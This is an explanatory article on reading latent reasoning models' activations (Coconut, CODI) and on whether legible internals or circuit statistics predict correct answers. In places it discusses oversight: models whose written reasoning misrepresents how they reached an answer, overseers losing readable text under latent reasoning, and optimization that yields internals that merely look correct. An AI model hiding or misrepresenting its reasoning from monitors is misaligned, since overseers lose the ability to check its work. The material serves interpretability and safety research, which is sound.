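# Legibility of a model's internals as a sign of correct answers, and what happens when it is optimized

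## What does it mean for a model's internals to be legible?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction through a very large amount of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are unlabeled lists of numbers. The legibility of a model's internals is how readily a stated method turns those numbers into steps or descriptions that a person can follow. The same numbers can look like noise with one method and like the steps of a calculation with another, so calling a model legible means little without naming the method used.

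Most of the tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its outputs. Much of this work aims at safety, for instance at detecting misbehaviour that a model's text does not show. Legibility also bears on the narrower question of whether an answer is correct.

### Activations, layers and the output layer

The model first converts each token into a vector, which in a small network such as GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within one position, as Kamath and colleagues (2025) describe the division. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. Layers add to it and do not overwrite it:

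$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses how much this additive form helps analysts, because it lets them split an activation into the contributions of separate parts.

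After the last layer, the output layer compares the final activation with every token in the vocabulary, gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) uses this loop to store intermediate work, since each token it writes becomes an input to the next pass.

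### Reasoning in activations instead of text

Latent reasoning models reason without writing out their steps. The best-known is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). After the question, a special marker switches the model into a mode where it feeds the last-layer activation at the current position back in as the next input, instead of choosing a word. Each activation fed back this way is a latent token. After a fixed number of latent tokens, six on grade-school maths problems, an end marker switches the model back to text and it writes the answer.

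Training begins with ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent tokens replace the first $k$ written steps, with $c = 2$ for the maths problems. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so it rewards latent tokens for helping to predict that text and doesn't require them to restate the steps they replaced. On GSM8k, a standard set of school maths problems, GPT-2 scored 34.1% with this method, compared with 16.5% when it answered directly and 42.9% when it wrote out its reasoning.

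*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops the stages and trains one network on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the network writes out the reasoning and then the answer. In the student task, it produces six latent tokens and then the answer. An extra loss term pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's across all layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". The training data leave out the last written step, because otherwise the teacher could copy the result from it and its activations at the colon would hold less of the reasoning. GPT-2 trained this way scored 43.7% on GSM8k, close to the 44.1% it reached with written reasoning. The gap was wider on the larger Llama-3.2-1B, at 55.6% against 61.6%.

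These are small networks. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, and the largest model in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which tests both methods on several base models, has about four billion. Both methods also train on step-by-step solutions that people can read, which may be one reason their latent tokens are readable at all.

### Tools for reading an activation

A reader can be any tool that turns activations into a score, a label or text. The simplest is vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an activation, as if the computation stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from Coconut. The problem asks how long Carmen spends solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the latent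 positions are projected in order, the top entry is 30 at one position, 40 at a later one and 70 at a still later one, with separators and end markers in between. These values match the steps of the expected solution: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. Projection is less reliable in the middle of a network because, as Barez and colleagues point out, activations there may not match the output layer's input format.

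A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher saves the activation at the end of each of 2,000 arithmetic answers and marks each answer right or wrong. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, and the weighted sum is its score for "right". A flexible enough probe can find patterns in almost anything, so the survey describes training the same probe on random labels as a control, to see how much better it does on the real ones.

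A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders address this difficulty by learning a large dictionary of directions and rebuilding each activation $h$ as a sum of only a few of them. That is, $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is the dictionary and most entries of $z$ are zero. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. A small dictionary might have one feature for the word "bank", while a larger one might have separate features for investment banks and river banks. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a transformation and not just a state. Neither kind of dictionary is unique. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features, which is a reason to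 be careful about calling any one set the model's real concepts.

An attribution graph connects features in a diagram for one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each feature drives the next. In a common example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" combines with "capital" to give "Austin". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as revealing the model's steps "(partially)". That qualification is warranted because the graph describes a substitute network, in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. In one test on an 18-layer model, the substitute, running without corrections, matched the original's top prediction on only about half of the prompts.

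The newest of these tools is the activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one together with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and verbalized the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote its second line, which ended with "rabbit".

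### Three senses of legibility

In the crossword problem and the Dallas graph, an observer recovers a sequence of steps and can check each against the next. This is the most demanding sense of "legible". The verbalizer gives the observer a description of a state. That description may be rich and may suggest what the model will do, but it doesn't necessarily show how one state led to another. A probe gives the observer only the value of one property.

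A probe makes a model legible only in the weak sense that someone can read a property off it. If the arithmetic probe identifies right answers very well, the researcher has several hundred weights and a number that predicts correctness, but still doesn't know how the model adds. Such a number is an internal correctness signal, meaning any quantity computed from a model's internals or its output probabilities that predicts whether the answer is right. Some of these signals are readable, but many are not. The probability that a model gives to its own answer is also an internal correctness signal, but it doesn't explain how the model reached that answer.

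### Legible, faithful and causally used

A reading can be clear and still be wrong. It is faithful if it is true of the model, and it is causally used if the answer depends on what the reader found. The crossword problem shows the difference. The entry "30" is legible as soon as the projection prints it. The reading "the model has worked out 10 × 3" is faithful only if the activation holds that product, and not a 30 that got there some other way. The product is causally used only if the rest of the computation draws on it, in which case replacing the 30 with a 50 inside the network should change the answer from 70 to 90.

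An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a probe will find even though no later layer reads it. They also complain that researchers tend to show that their explanations are understandable and give less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations.

Testing for use means intervening. One method removes from the activation whatever the probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the edited activation is

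$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and the researcher checks whether the model's behaviour gets worse. If it does, the model was probably using the information, though the removal may have damaged something else as well. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may keep a second copy elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with the couplet. They rewrote the description so that the rabbit became a mouse (and the carrot cheese), converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. That is decent evidence that the description had caught something the model uses, and weaker evidence that it had caught the whole plan.

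The legibility of a model's internals is different from the readability of its written chain of thought. Written reasoning is output, so anyone can read it without a probe or a projection. It can be clear while the activations behind it remain opaque, and it can also misrepresent them. Hao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may write one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another. Latent reasoning models do not write out their reasoning, so overseers lose the text they would normally read and have only the activations to interpret. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that this has raised safety concerns.

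### Measuring a correctness signal

We need two numbers to judge any claim that a signal predicts correctness. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the signal scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A signal no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

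The base rate is the share of all answers that are right. AUROC does not depend on it, but anyone who relies on the signal has to take it into account. A hypothetical sign of legibility that appears in 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.75 at any base rate, counting ties as half. The table applies this sign to three real base rates for GPT-2 Small, the first two from Dilgren and Wiegreffe and the last from Shen and colleagues.

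| Model and test | Base rate | Right, if the sign is present | Right, if the sign is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on ProsQA (logic puzzles) | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| CODI on GSM8k-Aug (school maths) | 42% | 66% | 17% |
| CODI on GSM-Hard (the same kind of maths with larger numbers) | 10% | 23% | 3% |

On the logic puzzles, legibility is a nearly useless sign of a correct answer, since answers without it are still right 93% of the time. On the school maths, it separates right answers from wrong ones quite well. On the hardest test, most legible answers are wrong, even though legibility more than doubles the odds of a right one. "93% of the legible answers were correct" could therefore describe a strong signal or no signal at all, depending on the base rate of correct answers.

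Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that in Coconut and CODI, they could decode and check a chain of steps more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. A developer could try to use this correlation by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the most readable internals, by rewarding a model for being readable, or by training it so that its steps can be read from its latent tokens. Each of these methods optimizes for legibility, but the correlation was observed in models that had not been optimized for it. Optimizing for legibility might produce more right answers, or it might only produce internals that look like those of a correct model.

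## Are correct answers reached through more readable latent steps?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the most thorough test so far. They decoded the latent tokens of four small models on more than a thousand maths problems and compared the right answers with the wrong ones. Earlier work had mostly examined a few problems that the model got right, which can show that a latent token sometimes holds a sensible number, but not that sensible numbers are more common when the answer is correct.

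The four models were Coconut and CODI, each trained once on GPT-2 Small and once on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all with six latent tokens. The maths problems came from GSM8k-Aug, which adds training problems generated by GPT-4 to GSM8k. Coconut solved 33% of the test problems on GPT-2 and 36% on Llama, while CODI solved 42% and 56%. For the decoding, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept 1,194 test problems with a usable gold trace, meaning a known correct solution written as a series of equations. They added alternative solutions from a second dataset, so a typical problem had five solutions.

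### Do the answers depend on the latent tokens?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested how many latent tokens the model needed, since there is little point in decoding tokens it can do without. They inserted the end marker after zero, one, two or more latent tokens, forced the model to answer, and noted when the answer stopped changing. In one maths problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, with 5 litres in each. The model answered 85 with zero or one latent token, 55 (the correct answer) with two, 165 with three, and 55 again from four onwards, so it needed four of its six tokens to reach a stable answer.

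They ran the same test on two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, which state rules about invented creatures ("Every wumpus is a zhorpus") and test whether an individual belongs to some category. On average, the latent reasoning models needed between 0% and 4% of their latent tokens before the answer settled, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. This fits poorly with Hao and colleagues' argument that Coconut solves these puzzles by exploring several paths at once in its latent tokens. On the maths problems, Coconut needed 69% of its latent tokens on GPT-2 and 23% on Llama, while CODI needed 54% and 38%.

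Latent tokens can contribute to an answer without changing it, for example by raising its probability. As a second test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent token with the average token for its position, which removes any information specific to the problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On maths it fell by 25 to 32 points in three of the models and by about 6 in Coconut on Llama.

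Coconut scored 98% on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 trained to answer directly scored 76%. This is probably because Coconut was trained on worked solutions and the direct-answer model wasn't. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models on the same data to answer either directly or through latent steps, direct answers came within 0.4 points of latent ones on both sets of puzzles. They also noticed that every PrOntoQA puzzle can be solved by following, at each fork, the category that appears more often in the puzzle. They suggest only that the models could be exploiting this rule.

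A readable chain of steps in a logic puzzle would therefore not explain the answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe dropped both datasets from the rest of the study. There is a good case for keeping the maths problems, because the four models in the main study clearly rely on their latent tokens to solve them. But part of that reliance may exist only because nobody trained those models to answer without them. In the models trained to answer both ways, latent reasoning did little for maths either, scoring between 2.4 points below and 5.9 points above direct answers.

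### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first looked for known solutions in the latent positions. They turned each gold trace into a tree, with the final answer at the root and the operands of each step below its result. In the problem about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus, 70 is the root, 30 and 40 are below it, 10 and 3 are below 30, and 5 and 8 are below 40. They then projected each latent position onto the vocabulary and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens.

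The search works backwards from the answer. It finds a trace only if every number in the tree appears in a top-ten list, with each operand at an earlier position than its result. Coconut's lists pass this test on Carmen's problem. The number 30 is at the top of the second list, and its operands, 3 and 10, are second and third in the first list. The number 40 is at the top of the fifth list, and its operands, 5 and 8, are second and third in the fourth list, below a separator.

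CODI stores less of the solution. For a problem solved by 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75, its lists contained 60 and 15 but not the numbers given in the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore ran the search twice, the second time allowing operands to come from the prompt even when they appeared in no latent token. An earlier version of their paper, which covers only the GPT-2 models, gives the rates for right and wrong answers under both rules.

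| Model on GPT-2 Small | Operands allowed | Gold trace found, right answers | Gold trace found, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | From latent tokens only | 65% | 24% |
| Coconut | Also from the prompt | 93% | 36% |
| CODI | From latent tokens only | 8% | 4% |
| CODI | Also from the prompt | 71% | 24% |

Allowing the search to use numbers from the prompt makes a modest difference for Coconut on GPT-2 and a large one for the other three models, Coconut on Llama and the two CODI models. In those three, the search found a gold trace for 65% to 71% of correct answers with prompt numbers and 8% to 17% without them. Across all four models, with prompt numbers allowed, it found one for 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones.

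Allowing prompt numbers makes the test much easier to pass. In Carmen's problem, the search would only have to find 30 and 40, so it would detect intermediate results in the right order rather than a complete calculation. A reasonable defence of the looser rule is that the model can look back at the prompt whenever it needs a number, so it doesn't have to copy it. But the claim that CODI's latent tokens contain the solution depends almost entirely on that rule.

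Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether ten entries per position were enough to spell out any arbitrary solution by searching for traces borrowed from other problems with the same number of steps. Even when they tried five borrowed traces per problem and counted any success, the search found one only 2% to 8% of the time, so it doesn't find just any trace. This is a weak control, though, because a borrowed trace usually ends in a different answer and uses numbers that aren't in the prompt, so it would tend to fail for those reasons alone. The 2026 study *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* made a harder comparison and found decodable arithmetic even in control models without the feedback loop or staged training that should produce it.

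### Why the search finds less in wrong answers

When the model's answer is wrong, the backward search starts from the correct answer rather than the model's, provided the correct answer is in the top ten at the answer position. Otherwise, the search is recorded as a failure. On GPT-2, the correct answer was in the top ten for 46.5% of Coconut's wrong answers and 49.9% of CODI's, so the search could not have found a gold trace for more of them than that, however readable the latent tokens were.

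Dividing by the ceiling shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers from 57 points to about 16 for Coconut, and from 47 to about 23 for CODI. Among Coconut's wrong answers where the search could start, the search completed a gold trace in about 77% of cases (36 out of 46.5), against 93% for right answers. For CODI the figures are about 48% and 71%. Because some gap remains, the intermediate steps seem to be present more often when the model is right. But much of the original difference reflects wrong answers in which the correct result was nowhere near the top of the list.

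In many wrong answers, then, the right solution was present, but the model answered with another. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, and the task is to find how much money she had at the start. She received 5 × 8 = 40 dollars, so she started with 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140. Its latent tokens contained 40 and 100, and 60 was sixth on the list at the answer position, so the search found a gold trace. The top entries suggest a different calculation, 100 + 40 = 140, which would be correct if Bailey had lost $5 each week.

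In Bailey's problem, the wrong calculation is just as readable as the right one, and a person who saw 40 followed by 140 could work out where the model went wrong. A search for gold traces looks only for the correct solution, so it doesn't measure whether the model's own reasoning is visible when the model is wrong. The search also can't flag doubtful answers, because it needs the correct answer to begin.

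The search also fails on some correct answers, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found three causes of this for Coconut. In a problem about crabs, the model skipped an intermediate sum and added three numbers at once, a valid route that was not on the list of known solutions. In a problem about watermelons, 30% appeared as "30" where the gold trace had 30 ÷ 100. In a problem about recycling, one intermediate result was missing although the final answer was right. They conclude that their rates are a lower bound on how much of the correct solution the latent tokens contain. The first two causes support this. The third is more ambiguous, because the missing number could have been merged into the next step, hidden by the projection's difficulty with long numbers, or never computed.

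### Decoding steps without a known solution

The second method, forward chaining, needs no gold trace. It tries to infer the calculation from the latent tokens. At each position, the program takes the highest-scoring whole number as the result of a step, then finds every way to reach it by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. Those can come from the prompt, earlier results or the list at a nearby earlier position.

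Several equations usually fit, so the program tests them by editing the prompt. It changes one number that the candidate step depends on, calculates what the step should now produce, reruns the model and checks whether the decoded number has changed to match. The program runs three such checks on each candidate. It then works backwards from the model's answer, right or wrong, and links the steps whose results feed into later ones. The chain is a verified trace if every step passes the required number of checks.

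Dilgren and Wiegreffe demonstrate this with CODI on Llama. In their example problem, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The top whole number at the third position is 17, and two candidate equations produce it, 5 + 22 − 10 and 22 − 5. A dash marks an edit that the program didn't use for that candidate.

| Edit to the prompt | Predicted by 5 + 22 − 10 | Predicted by 22 − 5 | Decoded number |
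|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | – | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | – | 16 | 16 |

The sensible equation passes all three checks, and the spurious equation passes only one. The fifth position holds 39, and the equation 22 + 17 = 39 passes three checks. The answer is 390, and the equation 39 × 10 = 390 passes two. The trace therefore counts as verified if the rule requires one or two passes per step, but not if it requires three.

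The method works only if a given position serves the same function in the original problem and in its edited versions. To support this assumption, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which found that CODI on Llama stores the first two intermediate results of three-step problems in its third and fifth latent tokens. The 17 and the 39 in the medals problem fit that pattern.

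However, 39 was already the top whole number at the second position, before the 17 that it supposedly depends on. When Ali's medals changed to 23 and to 21, the number there changed to 41 and 37, the correct new totals, so the 39 wasn't a stray entry. The program ignored this early 39 because nothing available at that point could produce it. So numbers need not become readable in the order the model computes them, and a verified trace can leave out part of what the latent tokens contain.

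For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining found a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks. The share dropped to 84% when each step had to pass two checks and 67% when it had to pass all three. The strictest figure is probably the most informative about individual steps, because a spurious equation can pass one check by luck, as the medals problem shows. But requiring three passes may be too strict for a model that solves only a third of its test problems, since it can easily get an edited version of a problem wrong.

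Verified traces were less common in incorrect answers than in correct ones, by up to 62 percentage points. At the setting with the widest gap, at most 31% of wrong answers had one. If the presence of a verified trace is used as a yes-or-no sign of correctness, a 62-point gap corresponds to an AUROC of 0.81, which is useful but far from decisive. Looking for a verified trace, unlike searching for gold traces, doesn't require knowing the answer.

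Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that when the model is wrong, it has often skipped one or more steps, and that skipping makes it more likely to miscalculate. That is plausible, but a miscalculation could also make a step look skipped when the model did take it. Forward chaining identifies a step only if correct arithmetic leads to the decoded number. If a model multiplies 8 by 7 and gets 54, a person would spot the slip immediately, but unless some other combination of numbers happens to give 54, the program finds no step there and the trace breaks.

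The edited prompts add to this effect, because the checks depend on the model handling each new version correctly. When Izzy's 5 was changed to a 6 in the medals problem, CODI's latent tokens correctly showed 16 for Izzy, but then showed a total of 40 instead of 38, and the model answered 400. If the program had used this edit to check the total, a genuine step would have failed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe mention this problem and vary the number of required passes to allow for it. The model presumably makes more of these slips on the sort of problem it originally got wrong, so some of the 62 points may come from how the method defines a readable step. This matters a good deal for the stronger claim that correct answers come from a more orderly process, but it hardly affects whether readability can be used to predict which answers are right.

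### Longer problems, another base model and other kinds of training

Even among correct answers, legibility fell in both models as problems required more steps. With prompt numbers allowed, the search found a gold trace in 99% of Coconut's correct answers to two-step problems, 95% for three steps, 79% for four and 38% for five. CODI's rate fell from 85% for two steps to 20% for five. The five-step figures are rough because they come from only 13 correct answers for Coconut and 20 for CODI.

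Liang and Pan (2026) found similar evidence on a different task in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* They trained CODI on problems that apply a polynomial rule repeatedly, where each step uses the previous result and only one chain of steps is valid. They could decode every intermediate value from the latent tokens when there were two or three steps, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe report in their summary of that work that the middle values were missing in longer chains.

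The model's latent steps are less readable on longer problems even when it gets them right, and it probably gets longer problems wrong more often, so part of the difference in legibility between right and wrong answers probably comes from the difficulty of the problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe break their rates down by length only for correct answers, so their results can't show how large the difference would be for problems of equal length. They also compare answers to different problems, while a developer who wanted to pick the best of several attempts would need a comparison of attempts at the same problem.

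The results vary more across models than the figures for Coconut on GPT-2 suggest. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced GPT-2 with Llama, the share of verified traces changed by at most 8 percentage points for CODI but fell by up to 49 for Coconut. At the setting with the largest fall, at most 44% of Coconut's correct answers would have a verified trace. Their claim that a trace can be found for most correct predictions therefore overstates the result for Coconut on Llama, at least at that setting.

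The two methods also give different results for Coconut on Llama. The search for gold traces still succeeded for at least 65% of the model's correct answers when prompt numbers were allowed. That search counts any number in the top ten, while forward chaining requires the top-ranked whole number to be correct and to change correctly after an edit. Many of this model's latent tokens seem to contain the expected numbers without ranking them first.

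Dilgren and Wiegreffe say only that this model seems not to "show its work" as much. It may have few steps to read, because it appears to get most of its correct answers without much help from latent reasoning. In their earlier tests, its answers settled after less than a quarter of its latent tokens, and replacing those tokens with averages lowered its score by only about 6 points. A Llama model trained to answer directly scored 30%, not far below this model's 36%. This model may also be an unusually weak example of its kind, since Shen and colleagues had reported 45% for the same combination. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the difference to training settings and defend their lower figure as in line with another published result for Coconut on a larger Llama.

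Legibility does not track accuracy from one model to another. Coconut on GPT-2 had the most readable latent tokens of the four models and the lowest accuracy, while CODI on Llama solved far more problems with less readable tokens. The link that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found holds among a single model's answers, so it gives no reason to expect a model with more readable steps to be more accurate than another model.

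Forward chaining also works only on problems that meet strict requirements. Every number has to be a single token, because vocabulary projection can't show longer ones, and no two numbers in a problem may be the same, because the program has to identify which one to edit. These requirements left 460 of the 1,194 test problems. Each step also has to depend on a number in the prompt and use one of a few known operations. A step that draws on general knowledge, such as the number of days in a week, can't be checked unless it also uses something from the prompt. Logic puzzles would be hard to check this way even if the models did use their latent tokens on them, because many steps would have the same result, "true" or "false".

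The most serious limitation is that Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their encouraging result "may be an artifact" of this. They expect vocabulary projection to work less well on models with weaker ties to natural language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text.

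## Which other internal measurements predict correctness, and do they add anything to length and confidence?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's methods apply only to models with latent tokens. Most language models still write out their reasoning, and for these, researchers have tried to predict correctness from attribution graphs, probes and the features of sparse autoencoders. Models are wrong more often on hard questions, in long answers and in answers to which they give a low probability, all of which can be measured without reading activations. An internal measurement is therefore useful as a predictor only if it adds information beyond difficulty, length and confidence.

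### Scoring a reasoning step by its attribution graph

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) judges each step of a written solution by the computation that produced it. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method has four stages:

1. They train a transcoder for every MLP in the model and put it in the MLP's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on any one token.
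2. They build an attribution graph for each reasoning step, at its last token.
3. They keep the part of the graph that carries most of the influence and summarize it in numbers. These include how many features are active and how strongly, how the features are spread over the layers, how densely they are connected, and how confident the model is in its next token.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled steps to predict whether a step is right.

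CRV doesn't use the meanings of the features in an attribution graph, even though a person can read the graph. It would treat an addition feature and a French-verb feature the same way if they were equally active and equally connected. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could check, for instance, whether an addition feature responds to numbers.

The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8k problems. Zhao and colleagues kept a label for the two artificial tasks only where a larger model and a checking program agreed on it, and relied on the larger model alone for GSM8k. They discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation from a wrong number counts as right.

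| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, CRV | AUPR, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.289 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.010 |
| GSM8k | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.143 |

In each case, the best other method was a confidence score computed from the model's output. Two probes on the step's average activation never scored above 0.56.

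AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged as the threshold loosens until it catches every error. A random score gets an AUPR about equal to the error rate, which is 0.012 on arithmetic. CRV's 0.289 is a large improvement, but it still means many false alarms. Suppose a developer runs CRV on 10,000 arithmetic steps, 120 of them wrong, and wants to catch 95% of the errors. CRV would also flag 37% of the correct steps, so the developer would get 114 real errors among almost 3,800 flagged steps. On GSM8k, catching 95% of the errors means flagging 80% of the correct steps.

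### What the graph statistics pick up

Confidence and difficulty don't seem to explain all of CRV's lead on arithmetic. When Zhao and colleagues removed the group of statistics that contains the model's confidence, AUROC fell only from 0.925 to 0.896, still far above that of the best confidence score. CRV also led within each group of expressions with five, seven or ten operators, so it wasn't just telling long expressions from short ones. But the comparison favors CRV somewhat, because its classifier was trained on dozens of statistics at once, while each confidence score was used alone. None of the methods it was compared with used a step's length or its position in the solution.

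The statistics about how features connect mattered least, even though the paper presents its statistics as a "structural fingerprint" of the computation. AUROC was still 0.909 without them. Removing the statistics about how active and influential the features are lowered AUROC the most, to 0.883.

Another test adds to the doubt about GSM8k. Zhao and colleagues also built the graphs at the last token before the model began each step. AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic but stayed at 0.70 on GSM8k. A graph built that early can reflect a bad plan but not a slip the model makes while writing the step. So on ordinary word problems, CRV may mostly detect where errors are likely, which is close to measuring difficulty.

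The classifier also transfers poorly between tasks. Trained on arithmetic, it scored 0.570 on GSM8k, below a plain confidence score, and trained on Boolean expressions it scored 0.444, worse than chance. Training on all three tasks brought the scores back to 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8k. If correct reasoning had the same orderly pattern in every task, a classifier that learned the pattern from arithmetic should also have detected it in GSM8k's word problems.

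*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) applies similar statistics to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers on each dataset. The correct answers had deeper, denser graphs than the wrong ones, with influence spread widely instead of centred on a few nodes. That contrast might well hold up, but we can't infer much from it about how useful the statistics would be where errors are rare.

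Zhao and colleagues then corrected two errors by editing features. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14 and then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98. CRV flagged that step because of an unusually high activation in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a single feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and reran the model from that point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the right answer. In the second case, the model treated the leading minus sign in −(5 + (4 × 9)) as a subtraction and answered −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply by −1 and answer −41.

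These edits are good evidence that the features cause the model to multiply, but weaker evidence that CRV's statistics capture the causes of errors in general, because Zhao and colleagues report two successes and no success rate. In both cases, a person also had to work out what had gone wrong before choosing the edit. The readable features helped with this, because the classifier's score alone would not have indicated that the model was multiplying too early.

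CRV takes too much computation for routine use. Training the transcoders for this one model took 10 billion tokens of text and 32 Nvidia H200 processors, and CRV must then build a separate graph for every reasoning step. Zhao and colleagues say it needs "orders of magnitude" more computation than simpler methods and describe it as a scientific instrument.

### Probes that forecast a right answer

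A probe costs almost nothing by comparison, and it can work before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activation at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and did the same for the others ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the score of a new activation $h$ is its position along it:

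$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. They found the direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73 to 0.83 |
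| The country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Simple sums | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| GSM8k | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning. Since it did well on simple sums, it seems to fail mainly on problems that take several steps, perhaps because much of what decides the outcome happens after the question ends.

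This probe seems to measure something closer to confidence than to how orderly a computation is. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt demanded an answer, and those questions scored lower than the ones that the models tried and got wrong. The probe can't be measuring orderliness, because it uses only the question and gives every attempt at it the same score. Much of the signal on familiar material is also available without looking inside the model. A classifier given only the text of the question beat the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. It usually did worse than the probe on the other factual questions, so the activations do seem to contain information about what the model knows that isn't in the question's wording.

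Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers to predict correctness from the activation at the first token of the answer. They report an accuracy of about 75%, and the average over six models was 74% both on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. This is a modest improvement on always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been right 63% and 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues also applied vocabulary projection at every layer and measured how uncertain each resulting list of words was. These measurements usually gave a higher AUROC than the raw activations. The two most important came from the last layer, where they record the model's confidence in its output. Earlier layers also contributed, and together they predicted correctness better than the last layer alone.

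### Controlling for length, confidence and difficulty

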